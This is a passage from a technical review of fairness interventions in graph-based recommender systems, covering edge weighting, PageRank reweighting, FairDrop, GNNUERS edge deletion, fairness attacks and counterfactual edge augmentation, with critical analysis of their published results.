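Mattos and colleagues prefer to compare the mix of pair types at each point in the ranking with the mix in the original network. This detects the male-dominated ranking, but, as Oldenburg and colleagues point out, a good score means only that the model has not amplified the existing pattern. A segregated network with equally segregated suggestions would also score well, even though FairDrop was meant to change that situation.

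### Learning a weight for each edge

Fair Edge Weighting leaves the choice of edges to training. It is one of three methods that Current, He and colleagues (2022) propose in *FairEGM*. Every existing edge gets an extra weight, which multiplies its normal weight in message passing. Two losses then train different parts of the model. A reconstruction loss, which rewards the model for recovering the known edges, adjusts the ordinary parameters. A parity loss adjusts only the edge weights:

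Parity loss = Σ KL(P ‖ f(v)), summed over all people v

P is the proportion of each group in the whole network, and f(v) is the proportion of each group among v's predicted links, with likelier links weighted more heavily. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match. In a network that is half female, the loss pushes everyone's predicted links towards half female, whatever their own gender.

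The weights are unbounded. A negative weight subtracts a neighbour's vector instead of adding it, and an edge can have a different weight in each direction.

To test the result, Current and colleagues took the 10 or 40 nodes closest to each node and measured how far those nodes' group make-up diverged from the network's. Lower is better in the two divergence columns, and each cell gives the plain model's value first.

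| Network and attribute | Divergence, nearest 10 | Divergence, nearest 40 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer, topic | 4.88 → 4.17 | 1.85 → 1.17 | 0.740 → 0.718 |
| Cora, topic | 3.79 → 3.81 | 0.914 → 0.719 | 0.730 → 0.726 |
| Facebook, gender | 0.136 → 0.217 | 0.0226 → 0.0171 | 0.786 → 0.787 |
| PubMed, topic | 2.43 → 2.31 | 0.185 → 0.196 | 0.847 → 0.834 |

Fair Edge Weighting reduced accuracy only slightly, but its benefits were uneven. On Facebook, the only network of people tested, the ten nearest nodes became less balanced on average, though the results varied so much between runs that a few bad runs could explain the decline.

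Another FairEGM method did better, cutting the nearest-ten divergence to 2.30 on Citeseer and 0.066 on Facebook. It adds a learned correction to each node, as if the node had an invisible partner. Current and colleagues argue that methods confined to the existing edges can use only the information already in the network. Edge weighting can do little for someone whose contacts all belong to one group. Current and colleagues also accept that parity is sometimes the wrong aim, for example when a minority community benefits from stronger ties among its own members.

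### Reweighting within limits

Unlimited weights can turn a network into something its members would not recognise. Wang, Zhou and Gionis (2026), in *Fairness-aware PageRank via Edge Reweighting*, let the user of the method cap the change to each edge. PageRank scores a node by how often a random walker visits it. In their experiments the walker follows an edge 85 per cent of the time and otherwise jumps to a random node. The method adjusts the probability of following each edge until each group's total score comes as close as possible to a chosen target. It adds no edges, and a probability p must stay between

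(1 − a)p − b and (1 + a)p + b,

where a limits the relative change and b the absolute change. In the tests b was 0.1, and a was 0.1 or 0.5. With a = 0.1, someone with five equal links has a probability of 0.2 on each, which can move between 0.08 and 0.32. Someone with ten links has 0.1 on each, and the lower limit falls to zero, so the method may cut any of them entirely. These settings protect the ties of people with few links much better than those of people with many.

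Older methods such as FairWalk make a random walker divide its steps fairly among groups at every node. Wang and colleagues require only the overall totals to be fair, which usually takes smaller changes. Capping those changes can keep the method from reaching its target. In a test on news articles, lifestyle stories started with 26 per cent of the total score. The uncapped method could reach almost any target share, but the capped versions fell short of targets above 50 per cent. In a small karate-club network, the researchers tried to reduce one faction's share from 52 to 10 per cent. The uncapped method did this largely by removing ties within that faction, so reweighting became edge dropping. The capped version removed fewer ties and ended further from the target.

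The news test comes closest to recommendation. Wang and colleagues built its network from reading logs, where an edge runs from an article in a reader's history to one that appeared later in the same log. The network contains only articles, grouped into lifestyle and society stories. The method can therefore balance attention between kinds of article, but it can't be used to check whether women get worse suggestions than men.

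### A user–item graph has no same-group edges

FairDrop's first step requires the nodes at both ends of an edge to belong to groups, such as genders. In a user–item graph, one end is always an item, such as a film, which has no gender. Treating items as a separate group doesn't help, because every edge then connects two different groups and the rule drops a fixed share of everyone's edges at random.

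Homophily can still operate indirectly, through the items users share. *General Debiasing for Graph-based Collaborative Filtering via Adversarial Graph Dropout* (2024) reports that users cluster more strongly by gender as a recommender adds rounds of message passing. But no single edge is responsible for a same-group connection. If nine men and one woman have watched a film, each man's edge to the film connects him to the eight other men and to the woman.

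The obvious fix is to label each item by the majority of its audience. A man's edge to a mostly male film then counts as same-group, as does a woman's edge to a mostly female one. Suppose seven men and three women have watched four films, and men account for 18 of the 24 interactions, or 75 per cent, as in MovieLens-1M. Each woman has watched film D and one other. The last two columns show how many edges FairDrop would keep per round on average with δ = 0.25.

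| Film | Men | Women | Label | Men's edges kept | Women's edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1 | Male | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| B | 6 | 1 | Male | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| C | 4 | 1 | Male | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| D | 1 | 3 | Female | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Total | 18 | 6 | | 5.00 | 3.00 |

Men lose 72 per cent of their edges and women lose half. The edges women lose are mainly to film D, the one film they all have in common, which falls from a half to a quarter of their interactions. The model would then learn about women mostly from the films they share with men. That might make the two groups' lists more alike, narrowing the list gap, but it would probably make films like D harder to recommend to the women who want them, which could widen the utility gap. At δ = ½ only four edges survive, one per film, so no two users share a film and collaborative filtering has no shared interactions to learn from.

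Majority labels also make tastes look homophilous when they are not. If men and women had identical tastes, men would make up about 75 per cent of every film's audience, and every film would be labelled male. All the men's edges would then be same-group and all the women's cross-group. With δ = 0.25, the rule would keep a quarter of the men's edges and three-quarters of the women's, leaving the two groups with equal totals. This amounts to the resampling described in the previous section, except that it also discards a quarter of the women's edges.

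One could instead label a film female whenever women's share of its audience exceeds their 25 per cent share of all interactions. A film with six men and four women would then count as female, and the rule would be more likely to drop the women's edges to it. Both definitions work poorly for items with very small audiences. Last.FM-1K has fewer than four listeners per artist on average, and an artist's only listener always matches the artist's label, so the rule would target the most distinctive part of that person's history. Xu and colleagues avoid audience labels by learning which edges to prune.

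Even with a perfect label, mixing would serve different purposes in social networks and item recommenders. In a professional network, a suggestion benefits both the person who receives it and the person suggested. If the system mostly suggests men to men, women miss out on contacts and job leads, which is the harm that Mattos and colleagues describe. A mostly female audience does no harm to a film. For recommenders, Dong and colleagues define fairness to users as similar recommendation quality, and removing edges between women and films that women like is an odd way to pursue it. The case for mixing is stronger when the items are job adverts.

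## Deleting the edges that help the better-served group

Resampling and FairDrop rely on guesses about which interactions cause the harm, namely those of the larger group and those between similar people, respectively. GNNUERS, by Medda and colleagues, instead uses the measured gap between the groups. It freezes a trained recommender and searches for a small set of interactions whose removal brings the two groups' NDCG closer together. The name stands for GNN-based Unfairness Explainer in Recommender Systems, where GNN means graph neural network, the family of message-passing models that includes LightGCN.

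The result is a counterfactual explanation that the model would have served men and women more equally if these people had never watched these films. Medda and colleagues describe the deleted edges as one possible source of the disparity and say they aim to explain it, not to mitigate it. The method can still look like a remedy because deleting the edges does shrink the gap.

### A switch on every edge

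GNNUERS attaches one adjustable number, p̂, to each edge of the training graph. A threshold on its sigmoid, σ(p̂) = 1/(1 + e^(−p̂)), turns that number into a switch:

p = 1 if σ(p̂) ≥ 0.5, and p = 0 otherwise.

An edge stays in the graph if p = 1 and is removed if p = 0. Since σ(0) = 0.5, p changes from 1 to 0 when p̂ falls below zero. In the first version of the paper, every p̂ starts at exactly zero, so the search begins with the full graph and a tiny decrease in p̂ removes an edge. The threshold alone would give gradient descent no usable slope because it is flat everywhere except at the jump, but the sigmoid has a slope at every point.

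In each round, the program builds the pruned graph from the switches, recomputes the degrees, runs the frozen model and scores both groups' lists. It then adjusts only the p̂ values to reduce a loss. MovieLens-1M has about 700,000 p̂ values. An earlier explanation method for ordinary graphs kept a number for every pair of nodes, which would come to about 95 million on MovieLens-1M, nearly all for pairs with no edge.

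Deleted edges are never restored. Rounding errors or dropout layers (which randomly disable parts of a network) can move a p̂ value near zero back and forth across the threshold. Without this rule, the edge would be repeatedly deleted and restored, which would disturb the updates. The drawback is that an edge deleted by mistake early on cannot be recovered.

On MovieLens, the search takes about five minutes for LightGCN and about forty for NGCF, a more complicated graph model. One run covers a whole sensitive attribute, whereas methods that explain individual recommendations need a run for each user.

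### The two-part loss

The search minimises the squared utility gap plus a penalty for straying from the original graph:

Loss = (S₁ − S₂)² + distance(Ã, A)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the average NDCG of the better-served and worse-served groups, and Ã is the pruned adjacency matrix. In the first version of the paper, the distance is 0.005 · x/(1 + x), where x is the number of changed matrix entries. Each deleted edge changes two entries, so the distance is 0.0033 for one deletion, 0.0048 for ten and 0.0050 for 7,000.

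Medda and colleagues chose this curve because it levels off later than the usual sigmoid, but it is still almost flat after a few dozen deletions, so further deletions barely change the penalty. The edit presumably stays small because the stopping rule ends the search when the gap no longer improves.

The averages S₁ and S₂ use the smooth version of NDCG, with its estimated rank z. Suppose a man's hidden film scores 2.0, one rival film scores 2.1 and everything else scores far lower. The film's true rank is 2. With γ = 0.1, the estimate is z = 1 + σ(1) = 1.73. If deleting an edge lowers the rival's score to 2.05, the true rank is still 2, but z falls to 1.62 and the film's contribution, 1/log₂(1 + z), rises from 0.690 to 0.719, while the true contribution stays at 0.631. The smooth score is somewhat inaccurate, but it rises as the film gets closer to overtaking its rival. A smaller γ would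 track true ranks more closely, but would give a useful slope only where two scores nearly tie.

Computing the score also requires knowing which films are hidden. GNNUERS takes these labels from the test set, the same interactions that researchers later use to measure the gap.

### Why one group's gradient is off

A gap can shrink from either side. When one edge's p̂ changes slightly, the squared gap changes at the rate

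2(S₁ − S₂) × (slope of S₁ − slope of S₂),

where each slope is the effect of that edge's p̂ on a group's NDCG. Following this full gradient would mean looking for deletions that raise the worse-served group's score, lower the better-served group's, or do some of both. Medda and colleagues worried that the two aims would interfere, because an edge that is worth deleting for one purpose may be worth keeping for the other. They therefore switch off the gradient for the worse-served group, which leaves

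2(S₁ − S₂) × (slope of S₁).

This gradient is positive whenever an edge helps the better-served group, so gradient descent lowers the edge's p̂. The search therefore picks the edges whose deletion would hurt that group most.

This simplification can select deletions that hurt both groups, because it ignores the effect on the worse-served one. Suppose deleting edge A would lower NDCG by 0.003 for both men and women, while deleting edge B would lower men's by 0.002 and leave women's unchanged. Only B narrows the gap, and it would rank higher under the full gradient. With the women's gradient turned off, A ranks higher because it lowers men's NDCG more.

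Women's edges can also be deleted, because a woman's interaction with a film carries messages to the men who watched it. A variant called GNNUERS+CN (for "connected nodes") removes only edges attached to users in the better-served group. Medda and colleagues introduced it to test whether that group's own interactions are enough to explain its advantage.

### Four datasets, three backbones

The experiments use Ta Feng and Insurance in addition to MovieLens-1M and Last.FM-1K. Ta Feng contains 708,919 grocery purchases by 25,741 shoppers and includes their age but not their gender. Insurance has only 346 customers and 20 products, so a ten-item list covers half the catalogue. It has about one purchase per customer available for testing.

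The three backbones are LightGCN, NGCF and GCMC. NGCF is the model that He and colleagues simplified to make LightGCN. GCMC encodes the graph into vectors and uses a separate decoder to predict missing edges.

GNNUERS narrowed the utility gap in most settings. The gender gap shrank with all three backbones on MovieLens and Last.FM, though on Last.FM it shrank less than the age gap. On MovieLens and Ta Feng, Medda and colleagues report significant improvements from deleting only about 1 per cent of the edges (roughly 7,000 on MovieLens). GNNUERS+CN generally deleted the fewest edges. The exception was Insurance, where no method consistently reduced the age gap and closing the gender gap took more deletions than in the other experiments.

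The choice of which edges to delete matters. Medda and colleagues tried two other methods as baselines: random deletion and CASPER, which removes the single edge expected to disrupt the rankings most. Neither reduced the gender gap on MovieLens or Last.FM, except with GCMC on Last.FM.

The significance tests deserve some caution. Medda and colleagues drew 100 random subsets of users, each with the same mix of groups, and compared the gaps before and after the deletions. Those subsets overlap because they all come from the same users. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the effect is consistent across these users, but much weaker evidence that it would recur with others, particularly on a dataset as small as Last.FM-1K.

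Each group's scores are less encouraging than the gaps between groups. The table shows the percentage change in NDCG under GNNUERS, with the better-served group before the slash and the worse-served group after it.

| Dataset and grouping | Better-served group | GCMC | LightGCN | NGCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, gender | Men | −24.2 / −14.6 | −22.8 / −17.6 | −7.8 / −1.8 |
| MovieLens-1M, age | Younger | −21.6 / −11.6 | −21.6 / −15.4 | −11.6 / −2.7 |
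| Last.FM-1K, gender | Women | −26.4 / −12.0 | −16.7 / −7.9 | −12.4 / −0.9 |
| Last.FM-1K, age | Older | −40.4 / −22.8 | −15.5 / −5.9 | −9.6 / −1.5 |
| Ta Feng, age | Older | −78.9 / −67.0 | −61.2 / −51.3 | −28.1 / −10.4 |
| Insurance, gender | Men | −20.0 / −13.3 | −12.8 / −5.2 | −9.6 / −1.2 |

Both groups lost in all eighteen comparisons. Both also lost for age on Insurance, which the table omits because the better-served group there seems to depend on the backbone.

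Medda and colleagues call the worse-served group's loss negligible. That is reasonable for NGCF except on Ta Feng, but hard to reconcile with the results for the other two backbones. For gender on MovieLens with LightGCN, the percentages and final scores imply that men lost about 0.030 of NDCG and women about 0.019. The gap therefore closed by about 0.01, roughly half of what women lost. These figures are approximate because the published scores have only two decimals.

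Of the three backbones, NGCF had the smallest losses, partly because GNNUERS also reduced the gap least with it.

GNNUERS+CN usually did less harm. On MovieLens, it cut the women's loss with LightGCN from 17.6 to 14.1 per cent. The worse-served group made statistically significant gains in two cases: men on Last.FM with NGCF (up 2.5 per cent, while women lost 4.1) and women on Insurance with LightGCN (up 1.5 per cent, while men lost 6.7). These gains are small and come from the two smallest datasets, but they show that removing one group's edges can occasionally help the other.

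### Levelling down

Levelling down normally leaves recommendation quality for the worse-served group unchanged, but GNNUERS mostly lowers it. Medda and colleagues attribute this to lost connectivity, since every deleted edge removes a route for messages that users in both groups may depend on. Switching off the worse-served group's gradient probably makes the drop larger, because nothing then steers the search away from deleting edges that group depends on.

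A utility gap can shrink because recommendations get worse for both groups. With GCMC on the Ta Feng grocery data, NDCG fell by 79 per cent for one group and 67 per cent for the other, leaving both at about 0.01. Two scores that close to zero can't be far apart, and a recommender that gave every shopper useless lists would have no gap at all.

Such losses are easiest to justify when people compete for what is being recommended. If men receive better job adverts than women, they may take posts that women would otherwise have got, and making men's lists worse could then leave more openings for women. But people don't compete for film recommendations in this way, as Ekstrand and Pera's argument implies. Even for jobs, NDCG wouldn't measure the benefit, because it scores each list separately.

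These losses don't make GNNUERS less useful as a diagnostic tool, because no user has to receive the degraded lists. Medda and colleagues acknowledge the loss to the better-served group and note that an operator could stop the search at a chosen level of fairness or utility. Stopping early would limit the loss but not turn it into a gain. For mitigation, Boratto and colleagues, from the same team, used the same technique to add edges instead. Medda's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Unfairness Assessment, Explanation and Mitigation in Machine Learning Models for Personalization*, classifies the deletion method as explanation and the addition method as mitigation.

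### Which edges the search deleted

Medda and colleagues looked for patterns in the list of 7,000 deleted interactions, since the list alone explains very little. They used NGCF, the model with which the worse-served group lost least. They sorted the users in each group by three properties: how many interactions a user has, how popular the user's items are, and how close the user is in the graph to others in the same group. For each property, they divided each group into quarters and counted the deletions in each quarter.

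On MovieLens, most of the deleted edges belonged to the better-served group. When users were grouped by gender, the deletions especially affected men who had rated few films, had few close connections to other men, and preferred either very niche or very popular titles. When users were grouped by age, younger users lost more edges, but there was no clear pattern in which younger users were affected. On Ta Feng, the search concentrated its deletions on older shoppers with many purchases and close ties to other older shoppers.

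On Last.FM, by contrast, the search removed edges both from women with short, isolated histories and from men with long, well-connected ones, although men were the worse-served group. The pattern of deletions by age is hard to interpret because the paper contradicts itself. Its scores show that older listeners were better served, but its discussion of the deleted edges treats younger listeners as the better-served group.

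Medda and colleagues conclude that the disparities stem mainly from differences between groups in activity and closeness. They also read the large number of deletions among men on MovieLens as a sign that men's over-representation causes the gap. This second inference is weak because they report each group's share of all deletions. Men supply about three-quarters of the interactions, so random deletion would also take about three-quarters of its edges from men.

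The finding about men with few films is more informative. Random deletion would affect them least, because they have the fewest edges to lose. One possible explanation is that removing edges from light users lowers the men's average NDCG with the fewest deletions. The average counts every man equally, and one deletion removes 5 per cent of the neighbourhood of a man with 20 films, compared with 0.2 per cent for a man with 500. That can't be the whole explanation, because on Ta Feng the deletions fell mostly on heavy users.

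Counterfactual explanations of a gap have a general limitation, because deleting an edge can effectively reduce men's scores even if that edge was not why their scores were higher. Similarly, a school might close an attainment gap by taking away the stronger pupils' glasses, but this would not show that glasses had caused the gap. Support for a causal reading would require deletions that bring men's lists down to the women's level without changing women's lists, and an explanation of why those particular interactions favoured men. The results with NGCF come closest to meeting the first requirement.

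### Reading the answers

Using the test labels makes sense for a method that explains past results, because it needs the test data to identify which interactions produced the gap in a particular test. Where timestamps were available, Medda and colleagues set aside the most recent 20 per cent of each user's interactions for testing, and they used those same interactions in the search.

A working service can't choose deletions this way, because the labels it would need are choices its users haven't made yet. Suppose one man's hidden film is *Alien*. GNNUERS can find the edges that push *Alien* up his list and delete them, which lowers his measured NDCG. Next month he may want a comedy, and the deletions may do nothing to his list or harm it in some other way. With about 700,000 switches to adjust, the search could easily overfit to one particular set of hidden films.

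The reported reductions therefore show how much the gap can shrink when the deletions are chosen using the same interactions that measure it, not how much it would shrink for users' future choices. A better test of GNNUERS as a remedy would choose the deletions using one set of held-out interactions and measure the gap on another. The datasets already have a validation set that could be used for this, though Medda and colleagues used it to decide when to stop training the original recommender.

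Freezing the model adds another limitation. If a service retrained on the pruned graph, the gap might stay small, reopen or reverse.

### Making the gap wider

In *Robustness in Fairness against Edge-level Perturbations in GNN-based Recommendation*, the same research team (Boratto, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) added or deleted edges to increase disparity instead of reducing it. They simulated an attacker who wants to make a recommender less fair, perhaps to damage a company's reputation. They used the same three backbones on MovieLens, Last.FM and Insurance, kept the models frozen, and used the test labels in the attacks.

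On the user side, they measured gaps in NDCG and in precision, the share of recommended items that are correct. On the item side, they compared how often the most popular fifth of items and the rest appeared in recommendation lists, relative to each group's share of the catalogue. They measured this with and without extra weight for high positions. An item-side gap of 0 means proportional exposure, and 5 means the popular fifth fills every place.

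User-side fairness was much easier to disturb. Fairly small edits could widen the gaps between user groups. With LightGCN on MovieLens, adding edges and deleting edges each raised the precision gap by more than 1,000 per cent, and some gaps on Insurance rose by over 10,000 per cent. These percentages depend heavily on the size of the original gap, however. A gap that grows from 0.001 to 0.011 has risen by 1,000 per cent but is still only about one percentage point.

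The item-side gaps moved less, mainly because many were already close to the maximum of 5. An attacker can't do much to worsen a system that already gives nearly all its places to popular items, so the small change doesn't show that such a system is robustly fair.

NGCF was the least sensitive backbone overall, which matches its weak response to GNNUERS. Boratto and colleagues suggest that its learned transformations and nonlinear functions dampen the effect of graph changes. On Insurance, however, its item-side gap widened steadily as edges were deleted. For both LightGCN and GCMC, adding edges changed the user-side precision gap more than deleting them did. LightGCN's NDCG gap held fairly steady even when its precision gap did not, so how robust a model seems depends partly on the metric.

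These attacks are worst cases because the attacker had access to the model and the hidden interactions, and the experiments put no fixed limit on the number of edits, although the loss favoured fewer. Ordinary changes in a service's data are not chosen to widen a gap, and random deletions usually had little effect in the GNNUERS experiments, so there is no reason to expect routine data loss to have the same effect.

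Deleting edges increased unfairness more reliably than adding them, and on the user side the deletions mostly removed interactions from the worse-served group. Additions had mixed effects and sometimes narrowed the gap. Some harmful additions gave more edges to the better-served group, but on Last.FM, attacks widened the gap while adding proportionally more edges to the worse-served group. Extra interactions can therefore make a group's recommendations worse relative to the other group's, depending on which interactions are added.

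## Adding edges for the worse-served group

GNNUERS could only remove interactions from the graph, and it usually made recommendations worse for both groups. In 2023, Boratto and colleagues introduced counterfactual graph augmentation, which uses the same kind of search to add interactions for users in the worse-served group while keeping every recorded one. The aim is to raise that group's NDCG to the other group's level.

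Boratto and colleagues base the method on the assumption that the better-served users' own actions led the model to favour them, and that the worse-served users lack interactions that would have done the same for them. Average history lengths fit this assumption except for gender on Last.FM-1K, where men are worse served despite having longer histories, so anything they lack is not a matter of the number of interactions.

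### How the search adds an edge

As in GNNUERS, the trained model stays frozen and a learned switch controls each edge. The difference is that the switches sit on user–item pairs with no recorded interaction. Each pair's adjustable number p̂ starts at −5, where the sigmoid is about 0.007, so every switch is off and the search begins with the original graph. A pair becomes an edge when its p̂ reaches zero. The search lowers the following loss:

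Loss = (S₁ − S₂)² + ¼ · x/(1 + x)

As before, S₁ and S₂ are the groups' average NDCG and x is the number of changed matrix entries. The second term has the same shape as the GNNUERS penalty but is 50 times larger. It levels off just as early, so it is nearly the same for a hundred additions as for several thousand.

The new edges all belong to worse-served users, but they also affect the other group's recommendation lists through shared films. Because the loss penalizes the squared gap in NDCG between the groups rather than low NDCG itself, an added edge that lowers men's scores can reduce it just as well as one that raises women's.

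The search selects edges that shift a woman's vector towards her hidden films, without checking whether she would like the films it adds. To move *Alien* up her list, for instance, it might connect her to another film that fans of *Alien* tend to watch.

### Narrowing the candidates

About 6.2 million pairs of a woman and a film have no edge in the MovieLens training graph, nearly nine times the number of edges it contains. Boratto and colleagues therefore tried several policies that restrict which users or items can receive new edges.

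| Policy | Users or items that can receive edges |
|---|---|
| Zero NDCG | Worse-served users whose ten-item lists contain no correct item |
| Few interactions | The 35% of worse-served users with the shortest histories |
| Niche taste | The 35% of worse-served users whose items are least popular on average |
| Distance | The 35% of worse-served users furthest from the better-served group in the graph |
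| Preferred items | The 20% of items that the worse-served group most prefers |

The first four policies restrict users and the last restricts items, so a search can combine one of the first four with the last. On MovieLens, for example, combining the few-interactions and preferred-items policies leaves about 440,000 of the 6.2 million pairs.

In the formal definition that Boratto and colleagues gave a year later, the preferred-items policy ranks an item by the worse-served group's share of its audience, regardless of the audience's size, so a film watched by one woman and no men gets the highest possible score. The distance policy averages the shortest paths from a user to everyone in the other group, but nearly all MovieLens users are close together. The closeness figures in Medda's thesis imply that about nine in ten pairs of users of the same gender share at least one film. If the proportion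 is similar for pairs of one man and one woman, the policy mainly picks women when an unusually large number of men have watched none of the same films. These women probably have short histories or obscure tastes, and two of the other policies already target such users.

### The first results

Boratto and colleagues tested the method with GCMC, LightGCN and NGCF, the same three backbones as in the GNNUERS experiments. The table gives the change in the utility gap on the validation set, which the search also used to choose edges. The first figure in each cell is for a search with no policy, and the second is the best result among all ten settings.

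| Dataset and grouping | GCMC | LightGCN | NGCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, gender | +15% / −54% | −100% / −100% | +7% / −100% |
| MovieLens-1M, age | +15% / −98% | −74% / −93% | +10% / +6% |
| Last.FM-1K, gender | −94% / −100% | +164% / −69% | −1% / −2% |
| Last.FM-1K, age | −90% / −97% | +271% / −97% | −33% / −50% |

With no policy, the search closed LightGCN's gender gap on MovieLens completely, but it widened the gap in six of the twelve cases. The worst was LightGCN's age gap on Last.FM, which nearly quadrupled. A policy could also widen a gap, as when restricting the additions to preferred items increased GCMC's age gap on MovieLens by 544 per cent.

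A search designed to shrink the gap can widen it, even on the data that guides the search. According to the 2024 study, this happens because the program starts recording the gap only after it has added some edges, and then keeps the step with the smallest recorded gap, even if that gap is larger than the original one. A simple fix would be to include the original graph among the options, so that the program could leave the graph unchanged.

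Restricting additions to users with zero NDCG was often effective, particularly for age on Last.FM, where it cut LightGCN's gap by 97 per cent. Restricting them to users with few interactions often changed nothing. For LightGCN and NGCF, the results matched those of the unrestricted search to the last published decimal, on both datasets and for both attributes. Perhaps the unrestricted search was already choosing these users, since one edit changes a short history more than a long one, or a programming error may have disabled the restriction in those runs.

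The improvements were much less complete on the test set. On MovieLens, the validation gap between genders fell by 100 per cent with both LightGCN and NGCF, but test gaps of 0.014 and 0.017 remained. Boratto and colleagues show the relative change on the test set only in a chart, so the starting gaps are hard to calculate.

### Comparison with earlier remedies

Boratto and colleagues compared their test results with those of three earlier remedies: resampling, balanced neighbourhoods, and a 2021 method that re-ranks finished lists to satisfy a fairness constraint. For gender, the table gives the NDCG and the utility gap after each treatment.

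| Treatment and model | MovieLens NDCG | MovieLens gap | Last.FM NDCG | Last.FM gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added edges, LightGCN | 0.135 | 0.014 | 0.409 | 0.030 |
| Added edges, NGCF | 0.130 | 0.017 | 0.398 | 0.077 |
| Added edges, GCMC | 0.123 | 0.022 | 0.392 | 0.024 |
| Re-ranking, BiasedMF | 0.112 | 0.013 | 0.245 | 0.049 |
| Re-ranking, PMF | 0.123 | 0.015 | 0.164 | 0.049 |
| Re-ranking, NCF | 0.120 | 0.015 | 0.202 | 0.023 |
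| Resampling, UserKNN | 0.131 | 0.024 | 0.411 | 0.106 |
| Resampling, ItemKNN | 0.134 | 0.030 | 0.286 | 0.116 |
| Balanced neighbourhoods, SLIM | 0.084 | 0.028 | 0.301 | 0.072 |

LightGCN with added edges had high NDCG and a small gap on both datasets. Re-ranking produced gaps about as small on MovieLens, but with less accurate models. Resampled UserKNN was slightly more accurate than LightGCN on Last.FM, but its gap was more than three times as large.

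However, each remedy was applied to different models, so the table can't separate the effect of the remedy from that of the model. For example, LightGCN might already have had one of the better combinations of accuracy and fairness before anyone edited its graph. The chart of relative changes is more informative, and it shows that the added edges reduced the gap most. They also left overall NDCG unchanged or higher, except with GCMC on MovieLens.

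### A larger test in 2024

Boratto and colleagues replicated their method in 2024 with eleven graph models, five other models and five datasets. They kept MovieLens-1M, replaced Last.FM-1K with the much larger Last.FM-1M, and added three datasets. Two contain check-ins at venues in New York and Tokyo from the location app Foursquare, and the third contains clothing rentals from RentTheRunway.

They kept the zero-NDCG, distance and preferred-items policies and added three more. One selects the worse-served users who were active most recently, and another "timeless" items, those with the longest time between their first and last interaction. The third selects items with high PageRank. For each model and dataset, they reported test results for whichever policy had the smallest gap on the validation set.

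The next table shows the results for gender on MovieLens, with NDCG multiplied by 100 as in the paper. The models not introduced earlier are graph models published between 2020 and 2024. The last two columns are calculated from the overall score, the gap and the groups' shares of users, assuming that NDCG remained higher for men than for women.

| Model | Overall NDCG | Utility gap | Men | Women |
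|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | 12.54 → 13.00 | 1.70 → 0.06 | 13.0 → 13.0 | 11.3 → 13.0 |
| SGL | 12.51 → 13.01 | 1.78 → 0.03 | 13.0 → 13.0 | 11.2 → 13.0 |
| HMLET | 12.19 → 12.65 | 1.49 → 0.16 | 12.6 → 12.7 | 11.1 → 12.5 |
| NGCF | 13.44 → 13.72 | 2.27 → 1.25 | 14.1 → 14.1 | 11.8 → 12.8 |
| NCL | 12.36 → 12.53 | 1.93 → 1.23 | 12.9 → 12.9 | 11.0 → 11.6 |
| XSimGCL | 12.03 → 12.16 | 1.71 → 1.13 | 12.5 → 12.5 | 10.8 → 11.3 |
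| DirectAU | 10.24 → 10.24 | 1.27 → 1.27 | 10.6 → 10.6 | 9.3 → 9.3 |
| SVD-GCN | 13.20 → 6.13 | 2.20 → 0.41 | 13.8 → 6.2 | 11.6 → 5.8 |
| AutoCF | 7.14 → 0.04 | 0.77 → 0.01 | 7.4 → 0.04 | 6.6 → 0.03 |

In the first six rows, women's recommendations improved while men's scores hardly changed. With LightGCN, women's NDCG rose by about 14 per cent. Neither resampling nor GNNUERS came close to this result on this dataset.

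In the last two rows, the gap shrank because the lists got worse. The added edges destroyed AutoCF's recommendations for everybody, and SVD-GCN lost more than half its accuracy. This happened because the selection rule picked the policy with the smallest gap and ignored NDCG. Rejecting any policy that cut NDCG by more than a few per cent would probably have caught both cases.

Boratto and colleagues have a plausible explanation for SVD-GCN's loss of accuracy. The model builds its vectors from a singular value decomposition, which breaks the interaction table into a few dominant patterns, and it learns weights to apply to those patterns. New edges change the patterns, but the frozen weights still fit the old ones. If this is right, SVD-GCN should lose accuracy whenever edges are added, and it did in all seven experiments. On Last.FM-1M, for example, accuracy fell from 19.07 to about 15. Retraining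 only the weights after adding the edges would test this explanation directly.

DirectAU failed in a less harmful way. Its search stopped after adding only a few edges, so almost nothing changed.

Results on Last.FM-1M were more mixed. The gender gap shrank from 3.17 to 1.03 points with XSimGCL and from 2.95 to 1.39 with LightGCN, but it didn't change with NGCF or SGL. LightGCN's overall NDCG also fell from 17.27 to 17.14, so part of the narrowing must have come from lower NDCG for the better-served group. That group lost about 0.5 points if it was men and 1.4 if it was women.

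The results seem sensitive to details of the set-up. With LightGCN on MovieLens, the remaining test gap between genders was 1.4 points in the 2023 study and 0.06 in the 2024 study. Both studies used the same method, but their training settings and available policies differed.

Every policy reduced the gender gap for LightGCN and HMLET on MovieLens. Boratto and colleagues single out the distance policy as particularly effective, and it gave LightGCN its smallest gender gap on Last.FM-1M. They also ran one experiment on each of the two large datasets to test different shares of users and items for a policy to keep. The original settings of 35 and 20 per cent were among the best, while very small shares tended to hurt both accuracy and fairness.

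### Why the gap often grew on Foursquare

On the Foursquare data, the added edges widened the gender gap for at least seven of the nine models in New York and for six in Tokyo. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | New York NDCG | New York gap | Tokyo NDCG | Tokyo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | 7.80 → 7.91 | 0.10 → 0.23 | 8.69 → 8.61 | 0.31 → 0.08 |
| HMLET | 7.76 → 7.89 | 0.01 → 0.74 | 8.85 → 9.12 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
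| NCL | 7.93 → 8.13 | 0.28 → 0.33 | 9.10 → 9.06 | 0.29 → 0.31 |
| NGCF | 7.88 → 8.39 | 0.24 → 1.30 | 9.24 → 9.39 | 0.36 → 0.55 |
| XSimGCL | 8.29 → 8.76 | 0.25 → 1.22 | 9.82 → 10.26 | 0.17 → 0.88 |

Boratto and colleagues offer several explanations. Larger datasets may give the search more to learn from and make the gap more consistent between the validation and test sets. The method may also work best when the worse-served users form tight clusters with shared tastes, which may be truer of film genres than of visits to venues. The Foursquare gaps were also small to begin with.

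The small starting gaps best explain these results. In New York, the additions changed NGCF's gap by 1.06 points, about as much as on MovieLens (1.02). A change of that size helped on MovieLens, where the gap started at 2.27, but did harm in New York, where it started at 0.24. So the added edges did affect the Foursquare models, but they were probably too strong or went to the wrong group.

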